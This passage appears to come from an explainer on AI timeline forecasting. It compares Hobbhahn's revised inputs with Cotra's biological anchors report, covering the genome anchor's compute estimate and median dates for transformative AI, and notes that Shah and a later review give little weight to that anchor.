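Hobbhahn's best guess also put F at about a third of the brain's computation per second, while Cotra had put it at ten times the brain's. With the other inputs unchanged, this lowers the genome anchor's estimate to about 1e32 FLOP. His median date for affordable transformative AI was 2036, or 2032 in the aggressive version, compared with about 2052 in Cotra's report. Faster algorithmic progress and the lower F affected these dates much more than the weight on the genome anchor did, because they applied to most of the hypotheses.

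Shah largely adopted the report's overall timeline but ignored the genome anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* likewise finds that the forecast barely changes if it uses only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. If the genome anchor were dropped and its 10 per cent shared proportionally among the remaining possibilities, that network's weight would rise only from 30 to 33 per cent.
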